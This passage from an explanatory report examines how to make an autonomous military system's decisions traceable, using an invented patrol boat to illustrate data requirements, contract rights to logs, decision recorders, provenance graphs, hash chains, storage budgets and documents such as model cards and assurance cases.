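| Model | Model 7, trained on dataset 12 |
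| Test | Images from a harbour that supplied no training data |

The total of 2,140 meets the first part of the data requirement, but 35 is far short of 500. If there was no moon at 02:40, the investigator has a plausible reason for the misreading, which he could not have found in the code or the decision record. Engineers could then add images from moonless nights, retrain the component and check whether it still classifies the skiff as debris.

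This kind of link is weaker than a link to code, because a dataset can satisfy every written requirement and the component trained on it can still learn to rely on the wrong feature. Data requirements for the driverless car would have exposed its fault only if someone had thought to ask for roads without a kerb. As with the robot arm's list of objects, people have to name in advance what matters, but the task is easier here because they can list ranges of light, distance and weather without foreseeing each object.

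Porter and colleagues consider it highly desirable, perhaps necessary, to validate training data, but they see no clear way for the department to do it on a large scale. Civilian companies can pay crowds of people to label images, but the military can't do that with classified images. Software could check the data, but then someone would have to check the software. If the department had a program it trusted to label the images correctly, they add, it might as well use that program instead of the new component.

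The aviation standard may not yet be ready to cite in a contract. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from that month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's website listed December 31, 2026. A buyer who wants to use the standard should check whether the final text has been published and, if it hasn't, write the data requirements directly into the contract.

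### Rights to logs, models and data

A well-written requirement is of little use if the supplier can lawfully withhold the records. Porter and colleagues report that the programs they had encountered refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions and, to protect their algorithms, refused to let testers fit recording instruments. The developers may have understood these systems well, but the testers could examine only outward behaviour.

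Holding the data is not enough either. GAO describes a project at the Federal Emergency Management Agency that uses a model to assess damage after disasters. Officials couldn't share the model's outputs with other federal and state partners because they had not obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract. In the same way, the navy that owns the invented boat might have the complete file from 02:40 and no right to give it to a civilian investigator. Its contract should include the right to:

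- read, copy and share the logs, including with outside investigators and courts;
- fit recording instruments and observe the messages that pass between components;
- keep a working copy of every software and model version that goes to sea, with whatever is needed to run it for replay;
- inspect the training data, the test data and the instructions given to the people who labelled them;
- keep using all of this after the contract ends.

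When a buyer rents AI as a service, as in most of the contracts and agreements that GAO examined in depth, the buyer may never possess the version that made a disputed decision. A vendor that runs the model itself can replace it at any time. The contract can require the vendor to keep a working copy of each version and to give notice before changing the model.

How far these rights should go is debatable. Porter and colleagues want the department to own rights to the decision software itself, partly so that testers can predict how a system will behave in untried conditions. To trace a decision, an investigator needs to read the records and run the software, but doesn't need to modify the software or give it to a competitor. Porter and colleagues admit that handing over rights is against developers' interests and that the department has historically failed to get them. The department may therefore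 find it easier to get narrower rights if it promises confidentiality, but it would give up the other benefits of ownership, such as reusing components in later systems.

Open architecture can reduce what the buyer has to ask for. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a modular design in which the government owns the interfaces between the main components, and says that US law requires this approach. On the invented boat, the recognition component's label and scores would pass through such an interface to the rules, so a government recorder could capture them without opening the component.

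Buyers have to settle these rights before they award the contract, because afterwards the supplier has little reason to give them away. This is hard to do well, even for experienced buyers. Officials on Maven, the military targeting program, brought legal, program and contracting staff together for a two-day meeting on data rights, but told GAO they still needed more training on the relevant clauses. The Pentagon had planned a toolkit of standard clauses for data deliverables and rights in 2022, but it was reportedly still under development in September 2025.

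### How much to ask for

Cost is a good reason to limit a requirement. If gaps are independent, raising the invented boat's success rate from 95% to 99% would require each link to be about 99.83% complete, so the supplier could lose only about one entry in 600 instead of one in 117. Instruments that record a system's internal workings also add design costs and complexity, and the guidebook warns that they can produce an overwhelming amount of data.

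Licences can cost more than equipment. Army officials told GAO about a proposal, which they rejected, for AI targeting software on the XM-30 combat vehicle. It would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The fee was for the software, but a supplier could charge for access to its logs in the same way. It makes sense to pay for a high success rate on decisions that could injure someone, and to accept a lower one when a survey submarine changes course in empty water.

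Suppliers may object to detailed records because they want to protect their algorithms, but confidentiality terms can deal with much of that concern. Armed forces worry about what an enemy could learn, and the guidebook acknowledges that an open architecture may give adversaries insight into a system's design. Someone who captured the invented boat and read its records could learn which scores made it call the operator, and disguise a craft accordingly. This risk is a good reason not to record some things, especially details that stay useful to an enemy for years, such as the workings of the model. A threshold is less sensitive because the navy can change it the next day. For most of the six links, encrypting the records and restricting them to a short list of authorised readers would be better than not keeping them.

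The invented boat's requirement does not force anyone to use a simpler, less accurate model, because an investigator can recover all six links without seeing inside the learned component. Some people fear that traceability would have this effect, and that would be a serious objection to a rule that every model must be readable.

Leaving out requirements to save time has slowed or weakened some projects later. Speed is still the strongest argument for leaving them out at present, given the pressure on the Pentagon to field AI quickly. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a conventional contract can take two years to award, by which time what the agency is buying is no longer innovative. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get new capabilities as fast as possible. Officials then found that they couldn't hold vendors to the weekly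 deliveries they needed, and they have been adding performance requirements to later contracts. An emergency-management project met its deadlines by using an existing contract, but as a result couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award. GAO looked closely at only 13 purchases and doesn't claim that they are typical, so we can't infer from these cases how often haste causes such problems.

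A buyer in a hurry can reuse a clause from an earlier contract and postpone anything that can be produced later. The supplier could finish the manual for investigators after delivery, and engineers could improve the software for viewing records while the boat is at sea. But recording the boat's settings, inputs, labels and software versions can't be postponed, because nobody can go back and record them.

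## Recording decisions while the system runs

The hypothetical patrol boat makes a new choice several times a second, and most of the data behind each choice disappears when the next camera frame arrives. Before a patrol, its designers therefore have to decide what the boat will store, how often, and how anyone can later check that the file is complete and unaltered.

### What to store for each link

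| Link | What the recorder should store | What an investigator loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The images and radar data that the software received, and the condition of each sensor | Replay, and any way to tell a bad picture from a misread one |
| What the system took the object to be | The score for every label, the contact's estimated position, and an identifier that follows the contact | Whether the misreading was a close call, and whether the software detected the object at all |
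| Settings and human orders in force | Current values, who changed them and when, orders received, and calls that nobody answered | Whether a person's choice affected the outcome |
| Software and model version | Version numbers and a fingerprint of the files actually loaded | Confidence that a replay uses the same software |
| Options weighed and option chosen | Every available action, the rule or score that decided between them, and the program that had the final say | Whether the software rejected a turn or never considered one |
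| Action carried out | Commands to the engine and rudder, and the measured heading and speed | Whether the boat did what its software selected |

Each entry needs both the time an event happened and the time the software received the information. *Composable Trust Infrastructure for Manufacturing Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives a factory example in which someone decides at 10:15 to rework a part, and an investigator later asks whether a temperature spike was in the database by then. Similarly, suppose a radar on shore detected the invented skiff at 02:39, but the radar's report reached the boat at 02:41. A file with only the detection time would suggest that the boat had the report when it held course at 02:40.

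The boat should store the scores as well as the winning label, because nobody could work out from the word "debris" alone that a threshold of 0.80 would have produced a call. Readers also need a warning that a score of 0.66 does not mean a 66% chance of debris unless testers have confirmed that about 66% of objects with that score are debris.

Repeating the threshold in every entry is safer than logging only the changes. If the boat logged only changes and lost the entry from midnight, every later decision would appear to have used 0.80. The console could also prompt the operator for a reason whenever he changes a setting. A reason such as "too many driftwood calls" takes a few seconds to type, and the commander would not have to rely on memory.

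A version number can be wrong if a technician loads the wrong file under the right name. The recorder can guard against this by storing a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short value computed from the file's contents. Changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the hash.

Another program may override the action that the autonomy software selects. The Department of Defense guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a separate monitor checks the autonomy software and can take over if it detects unsafe behaviour. If the invented boat had such a monitor, an investigator would need to know which program was steering.

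### A separate recorder or a built-in one

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on the flight data recorder. Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 parameters. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people.

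In their design, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot influence what the robot does. This makes the robot's behaviour easier to interpret. They also suggest using the record to help a robot answer the question "Why did you just do that?", but the robot would then have to read its own black box, which conflicts with the one-way design. A second copy of the log would probably solve this.

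The recorder holds a fixed number of entries and overwrites the oldest when it is full, so someone has to copy the data soon after an incident. By default, it samples movements and short-range sensors every two seconds and might save a camera image every 10 seconds. That may be enough for a slow robot in a hospital corridor, but the invented boat, at 10 knots, would travel about 51 metres between images and save only about six images of the skiff.

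The draft also requires little content. Sensor values, user commands, decisions and the reasons for them are all optional, as is the robot's version number. Operational entries could include every required field and still contain little more than times and checksums. The manufacturer or operator defines each numbered decision code, so an outsider would need their key to read it.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed that the black box record the internal states of a robot's "ethical governor", the part that handles ethical reasoning. It claimed that these records would show an investigator exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision. That is plausible if the governor follows written rules, but less so if a learned component gave the governor a wrong label.

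Porter and colleagues argued for making recording equipment part of the system from the start, and called this equipment a built-in infrastructure for recording data (BIRD). At a minimum, it records the inputs that the system received and the behaviour that followed. Testers with notebooks cannot do this because there is too much to write down and their descriptions are too coarse. Two nights that a person would describe as "dark, calm, small craft ahead" can give the software quite different inputs and lead to different actions.

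Porter and colleagues also wanted the results of intermediate steps recorded, so that testers could find the stage where an error began. This is easier in a system made of separate modules, because a recorder can capture whatever passes between them. In a single neural network, it is usually unclear which of the many internal values are worth saving.

The "infrastructure" in the name includes the route from the machine to the people who use the data. That route needs protection, because an enemy who could write to the records might corrupt the system's evaluation or later training. Porter and colleagues wanted people to be able to change what the system records. Testers might capture nearly everything at first, keep a core set of channels after fielding, and add others when they investigate a mishap.

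They suggest two other uses that could confuse an investigator. A system might log "shadow" decisions, meaning what it would have done with a capability it isn't yet allowed to use. Instructors might feed it artificial inputs during training exercises. Unless the recorder marks these entries clearly, someone could later mistake a hypothetical attack for an order or a simulated ship for a real one.

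Porter and colleagues call the part of this infrastructure inside the machine "cognitive instrumentation". The 2025 guidebook recommends it as a test method. It covers sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings, and how the system reached its choice. With these, testers can distinguish a coding error from a poor algorithm, too little training data or a faulty sensor. The guidebook also says that resources for the method are lacking, and that testers may still need explainability tools for AI components. Monitoring a running program usually takes some computing time too, so testers should test the boat with the same recording switched on as it will use at sea.

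The invented boat could combine the designs. Built-in instruments would capture the scores and settings, then send them over a one-way link to a separate, protected store.

### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph links each output to the data, software and people that produced it. Unlike a chronological list of entries, it shows which camera frame led to which label. The World Wide Web Consortium publishes a widely used model, PROV, with three kinds of item: entities such as an image or a report, activities such as classifying the image, and agents such as a program or a person.

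For the invented boat, part of the graph would run as follows:

camera frame → classification by model 7 → "debris, 0.66" → rule check at a threshold of 0.60 → "hold course" → rudder command

A side branch would link the threshold to the operator who changed it at midnight. An investigator could follow the graph backwards from the rudder command, or forwards from the operator's change to find every other decision that the new threshold affected. The commander would want to know, for example, if the boat had passed three more contacts that scored between 0.60 and 0.80.

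*Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a system called AIM that used forward links during operations. One component monitored messages between the other components and recorded how reports, tasks, vehicles and people were connected. When an intelligence report changed, AIM could alert the operator that an air vehicle's task needed review, and show why. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) applies PROV to documents that AI helps to write. Auditors can find the evidence for a claim, the model version that drafted it, and the person who approved it.

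Designers have to choose the level of detail before the system runs. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022) advises that the graph contain enough to support every explanation the designers have specified. This means starting from people's questions and working back to the data needed to answer them.

A graph alone doesn't give investigators all the information they need. *Composable Trust Infrastructure* argues that provenance can identify the source of a reading without showing that a record was valid, that a database history can show what the database contained at 10:15 without showing who decided what, and that a decision record can name the person without showing whether the evidence was trustworthy. It proposes using the same identifiers in all three so that an investigator can combine the information. The evaluation used simulated factory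 data, so it doesn't show how well this works with real equipment.

An arrow in a graph shows only that an input went into a decision. To find out whether the input made a difference, the investigator has to replay the decision with that input changed.

### The space battle-management prototype

A laboratory in Colorado Springs has tried to build such a graph for software from dozens of organisations, as part of a US military prototype. The laboratory works on space domain awareness, which means tracking objects in orbit and working out what they are doing. The prototype's seven subsystems take in sensor data, assess whether an object is hostile, and recommend a response. A person chooses the response, so the prototype is a decision aid rather than an autonomous system, but it poses the same problem because a long chain of software decisions leads to a single output.

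Pratti, Bagchi and Latif (2025), in *Data and Decision Traceability for SDA TAP Lab’s Prototype Battle Management System*, explain that the operator saw only the recommendation. If an early algorithm made a mistake, nobody could easily find it. Their company, Space Protocol, adapted a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for tracing parts through a manufacturing supply chain. It works in five steps:

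1. Each algorithm publishes its results on a shared message bus, a common channel that the other algorithms can read, instead of sending them directly to another program.
2. A header gives the message a unique identifier, a time, a data type, the name of its provider, and a hash.
3. The header also lists the message's "parents", the earlier messages that the algorithm used, with the identifier and hash of each. For data from outside the system, it lists the web address, the query, and a hash of the resource.
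4. A graph database stores this information, with links from each message to its parents.
5. A user selects a decision on a screen and follows the links back.

In their example, a satellite breaks up and the system discovers a new object. An engineer who doubts the discovery can trace it back through each message and outside source to the request to investigate the breakup, and look for the step where bad data came in.

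Pratti and colleagues print one sample header, for a message that corrects a telescope's observation. The table compares it with the six links.

| Link | Sample header |
|---|---|
| Sensor input | The observation, and a link to the original |
| What the system took the object to be | A catalogue number for the satellite |
| Settings and human orders in force | No field |
| Software and model version | Versions for the message and the data, but none for the algorithm |
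| Options weighed and option chosen | The corrected result, with no field for rejected alternatives |
| Action carried out | None, because the message only corrects data |

Other messages could contain more, and the designers could publish an operator's orders as separate messages. The missing software version is a more serious gap, because an investigator could see that an algorithm produced a bad result and still not know which version to rerun.

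The parent links also depend on each algorithm declaring what it used. If a supplier's program uses five messages but lists only four, the graph will look complete even though a link is missing. The bus might show that the program received the fifth message, but not that it used it. For outside data, the hash can show whether the source now returns something different, but it can't be used to recover the original data.

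In early 2025, the developers were still connecting algorithms to the bus and building the database and the screen. *Towards an AI-enabled Space Battle Management System* (Latif, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) reports later progress, including a display that traces a "potential threat" warning back to the events that triggered it. The developers say their software can reconstruct a chain of decisions within milliseconds in a graph of a million items. This is their own figure, and it doesn't show whether the chain is complete or whether an outsider can understand it. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that worked on the project, describes the data layer as part of a "minimum viable product" in *Breakthroughs in Trusted Space Data* (2025), so the design should be treated as promising but unproven.

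### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

After an accident, several people might want the invented boat's threshold to read 0.80. A hash chain makes it hard to change the number unnoticed. The recorder computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

H₁ = hash(entry 1)
H₂ = hash(entry 2 and H₁)
H₃ = hash(entry 3 and H₂)

and so on. If someone changes entry 2, then H₂ no longer matches, and neither does any later hash.

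A person with full access to the file could alter an entry and recompute all the later hashes, so someone else has to hold a copy of one. Suppose the boat sends its latest hash to an independent office ashore every minute. A common hash takes 32 bytes, so 72 hours of hashes would total only about 138 kB. If anyone altered the 02:40 entry the next morning, the recomputed chain would not match the office's copies.

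Latif and colleagues use a more elaborate version because the people who run a message bus can delete messages or set rules that discard old ones. Their system puts hashes of the messages on a shared ledger that no single organisation can rewrite, and suppliers sign what they produce. The signatures are meant to withstand future quantum computers, since the records may need to last for decades. A ledger makes sense when many suppliers have reason to distrust each other, but a navy with one boat could get most of the benefit by sending its hashes to an accident investigator.

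The ethical black box has weaker protection. Its draft standard uses a non-cryptographic checksum, which detects accidental damage but not tampering by someone who recomputes the checksum. The draft also specifies a 64-bit checksum but leaves space for only eight hexadecimal characters, which hold 32 bits.

Even a perfect chain has limits:

- It cannot show that an entry was true. If the software labelled a skiff "debris", the chain preserves that mistake.
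- It cannot show that the recorder captured everything. A chain with no thresholds in it can be intact.
- A mismatch does not identify the cause, which could be a forger or a failing disk. A signature identifies the key that someone used, but not necessarily the person at the console.
- It does not protect entries made after the last hash left the boat.
- It cannot restore the original entry.

A lawyer told that a log is "tamper-proof" should ask who held the outside copies, how often they received them, and what the recorder did not capture.

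### Seventy-two hours on the patrol boat

Suppose the invented boat patrols for 72 hours, or 259,200 seconds. Its camera produces 2.5 MB of compressed video a second, and its software writes ten 2 kB decision entries a second. The designers could keep all the video, or only the 120 seconds around each of 200 flagged decisions.

| Data | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All video | 2.5 MB × 259,200 | 648 GB |
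| All decision entries | 10 × 2 kB × 259,200 | 5.2 GB |
| Video around flagged decisions | 200 × 120 × 2.5 MB | 60 GB |

Keeping the entries and the selected video takes about 65 GB, a tenth of what it takes to keep everything. (Raw radar data would add to both totals.)

The boat should keep a decision entry for every pass through the loop, since the entries are small. The contract defines a decision as a change in a label or response, but if the boat recorded only changes, a lost entry would look the same as a decision to carry on. When every pass has an entry, a lost one leaves a visible gap.

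Selecting which video to keep is riskier. Suppose the boat keeps video of a decision only when it turns, calls the operator, or has a top score within 0.05 of the threshold. At 02:40 it did not turn or call, and its top score of 0.66 was 0.06 above the threshold. The boat would therefore have discarded the video of the one event the commander asked about.

The rule would also miss a confident mistake, such as labelling a swimmer as debris with a score of 0.97. If the software never detected the swimmer, there would be no label to flag. Salt building up on the lens over ten hours might not trigger a flag either, although it could affect hundreds of decisions.

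The length of each clip matters too. At 10 knots the boat covers the 300 metres to the skiff in about 58 seconds, so a clip that covers 60 seconds on either side of the decision barely includes the whole approach. At 5 knots the approach takes almost two minutes, so the clip would end with the boat only about halfway there.

A better rule would flag anything that passes within 50 metres, whatever its label. It would have flagged the skiff, but not an object that the radar and camera software both missed. The boat could also save 100 random one-minute clips, using 15 GB of storage, so that testers could look for objects the software never detected.

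For this boat, though, keeping all the video until it returns is probably best, since 648 GB fits on a single one-terabyte drive. Sending the data by radio is much harder. At 1 MB a second, all the video would take seven and a half days, the selected data about 18 hours, and the decision entries alone less than an hour and a half. Once the boat is back, the navy could store 30 days of continuous video in about 6.5 TB, so the man in the skiff would have some time to complain before anyone deletes it. Selection makes more sense for large fleets, machines with many cameras, and small craft with little spare power.

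Compressed video may not allow an exact replay, because the recognition component might have received the image before compression. The recorder could save the original image for each flagged decision. An uncompressed colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes about 6.2 MB, so 200 of them would add only 1.2 GB.

### How records fail

Even the small decision log would contain about 2.6 million entries, far too many to read. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends graphical displays of a system's internal state that highlight uncertainty. These help people find a starting point, but they would tend not to highlight mistakes made with high confidence, so investigators also need to search the raw entries by time, contact and distance.

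Differences between clocks can change who appears to be at fault. If the operator had ordered the invented boat to turn too late, but his console's clock ran 30 seconds slow, the order would appear to have arrived in time. At 10 knots, even a two-second difference between the camera's clock and the navigation system's clock misplaces the boat by just over 10 metres, which is more than the position tolerance suggested for the contract.

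The ethical black box stores both the robot's time and its own, so an investigator can correct for any difference between the two clocks. A sample log in its draft standard shows why entries need serial numbers as well as times. The command "Run" appears between entries from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40 but has the time 08:40:27.1, the same as an earlier "Halt". This is surely a slip, but if a real log contained the same error, an investigator who sorted it by time would conclude that the user gave both orders at once.

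Settings go unrecorded when people change them outside the main console. A technician might adjust the radar's sensitivity with a knob or edit a file from a laptop. A default value might also never appear in the log because nobody chose it. The boat should save its whole configuration at the start of a patrol and after any change. It can't record the position of a knob that has no sensor, so the designers have to add a sensor, lock the knob, or make the crew write the position down.

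Links often break where software combines data. Suppose the invented boat's radar lists an object as contact 114, the camera software lists it as object 9, and another program merges the two as contact 27. If the merge isn't recorded, nobody can trace the label "debris" back to a radar echo. The link also breaks if a storage rule deletes the messages that the graph points to. Engineers can check for these gaps during the patrol, before any inquiry, by counting the entries whose parents are missing.

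Classification can make a complete record useless to the person who needs it. The guidebook lists the conflict between sharing data and protecting classified information as a problem for testers, and lawyers face it too. If one secret radar parameter makes the whole entry secret, the skiff owner's lawyer may not be allowed to see even the threshold. Designers can reduce the problem by storing secret values in their own fields and hashing each field separately. The navy could then remove a secret field and still let the lawyer check that nobody had altered the rest.

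Someone can work out a short secret value from its hash. A threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 in steps of 0.01, for example, has only 101 possible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to each field before hashing prevents this. If the dispute is about the secret field itself, no technical measure will help, and a judge or investigator with clearance has to read it.

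A language model's written reasoning can also be filed as a record of what caused an action, even though the text may have had little effect on it. If the invented boat's screen had displayed "debris: low in the water, no lights", the recorder should save that text as something the operator saw, along with the time and the version of the model that wrote it. The text would be good evidence of why he did nothing, but not of why the software scored the skiff as it did.

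The same caution applies to summaries that software writes later. Latif and colleagues are exploring a chat interface in which operators could ask why one sensor took priority over another and get answers based on the stored records. They acknowledge that it would need controls on hallucination, the tendency of language models to make false statements. Each answer should list the entries it relies on so that readers can check them. The answers should be kept separate from the original records so that nobody searching those records later mistakes them for evidence.

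### A logging standard that is nearly finished

Buyers may soon be able to cite an international standard for some of this. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an "information model" for logging events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 18, 2025 and February 10, 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). On June 5, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final draft stage but was not finished. It is unclear whether ISO has published it since, so buyers should check ISO's catalogue. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 14, 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

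A companion European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is further behind. It went out for comment as a draft in May 2026, and its first part deals with logging under the EU AI Act. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it covers how organisations use risk management to identify which events to log, what deployers should monitor, and what the instructions for use should contain. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for guidance.

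Organisations are meant to use ISO/IEC 24970 together with a risk management system. This is sensible for a standard that has to cover both recruitment software and rescue boats, but it leaves each organisation largely to decide which events to log. Two suppliers could follow the same process and disagree about whether to log a change to a threshold. A navy could still use the standard for common formats and terms, even though the AI Act excludes exclusively military systems. The navy would need to specify in the contract the threshold, the scores and the other fields of the six links.

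## Documents for readers outside the design team

The decision record from the invented patrol boat would show that the learned component scored the skiff 0.66 for debris, but not how often the component makes that mistake, what data it was trained on, or whether anyone had approved a threshold of 0.60. The harbour commander would have to look for those answers in other documents, most of them written before the boat goes to sea.

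Each reader needs different information, so organisations split it among several documents. The table shows one way to do this for the boat. Real organisations divide the information differently, and "statement of limits" is a working name, not an official title.

| Document | Question it answers | Who writes it | Who reads it | When to update it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet for training data | Where did the data come from, and what are they unsuitable for? | The people who collected and labelled the data | Engineers, testers | When anyone adds, removes or relabels data |
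| Model card | What is this version for, and where does it fail? | The team that trained the component | Engineers, testers, weapons reviewers | With every new version |
| System card | How do the components and safeguards work together? | The company that assembled the boat | Buyers, testers, the commander's staff | When any component or default setting changes |
| Assurance case | Why should anyone believe this claim about the boat? | Safety engineers and testers | The official who approves the boat | After a new version, a new use or a new objection |
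| Responsible-AI worksheets | Which risks has the project found, and who is dealing with them? | The program manager and the supplier's engineers | Program officials, review boards | At each stage of the project |
| Operator's manual | What will the boat do, what will it get wrong, and what do I do then? | The supplier, with working operators | Operators, trainers | When the boat's behaviour or controls change |
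| Commander's statement of limits | Where may I use it, and with which settings? | Testers and the approving official | Commanders, mission planners | After new test results, or before a new kind of mission |
| Legal review file | What did the lawyer approve, on what facts and conditions? | The reviewing lawyer | Legal advisers, commanders, investigators | When the weapon or its intended use changes |

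An omission in one document can spread to the others. Only 35 of the boat's 2,140 training images came from moonless nights. If the datasheet leaves that out, the author of the model card may not think of testing the component in the dark, and the manual will then give the operator no warning.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated their proposal for datasheets in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed model cards in 2019. Model cards later became a built-in feature of Hugging Face, a public library of AI models (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*).

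A datasheet describes a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and possible biases, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). One of the datasheet's standard questions is whether there are tasks the data should not be used for. A model card lists a model's performance, intended use, limitations, version and date, and gives an address for questions.

The version number connects the card to the decision record. An investigator who finds "model 7" in the record from 02:40 needs the card for model 7, even if the boat now runs model 9. The supplier therefore has to keep the old cards.

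AI companies publish system cards with their major models to describe the safeguards and tests as well as the model. A system card for the invented boat would cover the radar, camera, written rules and threshold. A buyer who read only the model card could learn how often the component misreads a skiff, but not that an operator can stop the boat from calling about it by changing a setting.

### Worksheets and toolkits in US defence

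The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, turned the Pentagon's AI principles into worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system. Eleven vendors tried them in 2022, with mixed results, according to the unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. Some first answers were too short for anyone to judge whether the project complied. The unit roughly estimates that completing a worksheet properly takes two to six hours, depending on the project's risks. One vendor was reluctant to explain how it checked for bias because it feared revealing its algorithm. The unit resolved this by promising confidentiality and asking the vendor to describe its measurements instead of sharing its source code.

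A completed worksheet shows that people have raised and documented the issues. According to the unit, it does not show that they have resolved them, so a commander should not treat the worksheet as a certificate.

The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* is broader. A team writes each risk as a "statement of concern" and follows it through six steps whose initials spell SHIELD. For the invented boat, the statement might be "small wooden boats go undetected in heavy rain".

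1. **Set foundations.** The team identifies the relevant laws, policies and risks, and writes the statement.
2. **Hone operationalizations.** It chooses a measure, such as the share of wooden boats that the software detects in time.
3. **Improve and innovate.** Engineers adjust the radar.
4. **Evaluate progress.** Testers measure detection again.
5. **Log for traceability.** Someone checks that the documents are in order and passes on the lessons.
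6. **Detect via continuous monitoring.** The navy watches for a fall in performance once the boat is in service.

Some of the toolkit's questions are "gates", which a team should settle before moving to the next stage. Labels on each item show which roles are responsible for it. The toolkit is voluntary, but its records can support a legal review or the senior review under Directive 3000.09.

The toolkit's future is uncertain. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention ethical use and casts suspicion on the idea of AI responsibility. A program manager who plans to rely on the toolkit should first check that someone still maintains it.

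### An assurance case for one claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence attached to each claim, that a system is fit for a stated use. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends breaking a broad claim, such as "the boat is safe", into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. The case should also include possible objections, or "defeaters", and the replies to them. Here is a small case for the invented boat.

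| Part | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the wrong label scores highest for a contact, the boat calls the operator at least 90% of the time |
| Argument | The boat calls whenever the highest score is below the threshold, and wrong labels usually score low |
| Evidence about the rule | Testers simulated 1,000 contacts with scores below the threshold, and the boat called every time |
| Evidence about the scores | In sea trials, the wrong label scored highest for 200 contacts, and 190 of those scores were below 0.80 |
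| Objection | The operator can lower the threshold to 0.60, and only 120 of the 200 scores were below that |

With the threshold at 0.80, the boat would have made calls about 190 of the 200 contacts, or 95%. Allowing for chance in a sample of 200, the true rate is probably between 91% and 97%, so the evidence supports the claim. At 0.60, the boat would have made calls about only 120, or 60%, and the claim fails. The skiff scored 0.66, so the boat would have called about it at the 0.80 threshold but not at 0.60.

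The objection defeats the argument, which assumed that the threshold would stay at 0.80. It doesn't dispute any of the evidence, so more sea trials would not help. The supplier could prevent anyone from setting the threshold below 0.80. Alternatively, the claim could cover only thresholds of 0.80 and above, with that minimum included in the commander's statement of limits. This is cheaper, but it depends on tired operators observing the minimum.

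Another objection is that the trials may not apply to later versions of the system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that developers change configurations quickly, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. If the supplier installs model 8, someone has to collect the scores again.

An assurance case is useful to outsiders because they can question it one step at a time. The harbour commander can't judge whether "the boat is safe", but she doesn't need engineering knowledge to ask what happens if someone lowers the threshold. According to the guidebook on autonomous systems, these cases take a lot of time, become intricate for complex systems, and make it hard to say how much confidence the whole argument deserves. A small project could reasonably write assurance cases only for claims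 whose failure might injure someone.

### One limitation, written for four readers

The claim in that case covers only objects that the boat registers as contacts. Wood reflects radar weakly, and echoes from heavy rain can hide the weak return. Suppose testers sent the invented boat towards small wooden boats 500 times in daylight, with 400 runs in clear weather and 100 in heavy rain. Its software detected the wooden boat before it came within 150 metres in 388 of the clear-weather runs (97%) and 81 of the runs in heavy rain.

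| Reader | What the document should say |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Detection of wooden boats under 6 metres long, by 150 metres: 97% in clear weather (388 of 400; likely range 95–98%) and 81% in heavy rain (81 of 100; likely range 72–88%). Rain echoes probably mask weak returns. Adjust the rain filter, then repeat the trials in both conditions, because a change that helps in rain could do harm in clear weather. |
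| Operator | The boat detects 97% of small wooden boats in clear weather and 81% in heavy rain. In heavy rain it misses about one in five, and it will not call you about a boat it has missed, whatever the threshold. An empty screen does not mean clear water. Slow to 5 knots and watch the camera picture yourself. |
| Commander | The boat detects 97% of small wooden boats in clear weather and 81% in heavy rain. If a patrol meets ten of them in heavy rain, expect it to miss about two. Do not send it through the fishing channel in heavy rain without a crewed escort. |
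| Lawyer | The boat detects 97% of small wooden boats in clear weather and 81% in heavy rain. The harbour commander received these figures on March 5. In heavy rain, an empty screen is poor evidence that no civilian boat is nearby, so before any attack by an armed version someone would have to check by other means. Nobody has run these trials at night. |

The commander may also want to know how likely a patrol is to miss at least one boat. If misses are independent, the chance with ten boats in heavy rain is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or about 88%. In clear weather it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, which is still a risk to plan for.

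Giving the operator one combined detection rate instead of two would hide the problem with rain. The boat detected 469 of the 500 wooden boats, or about 94%, but that figure depends on how often the testers ran trials in rain. If half the trials had been in rain, the same two rates would have averaged 89%.

All four texts also need the same definition of detection. The system can detect a skiff and still label it "debris", so the rate of correct responses in heavy rain is at most 81% and may be lower.

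### How complete the documents are

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models there had a model card. Half of the roughly 1.25 million cards were shorter than about 240 words.

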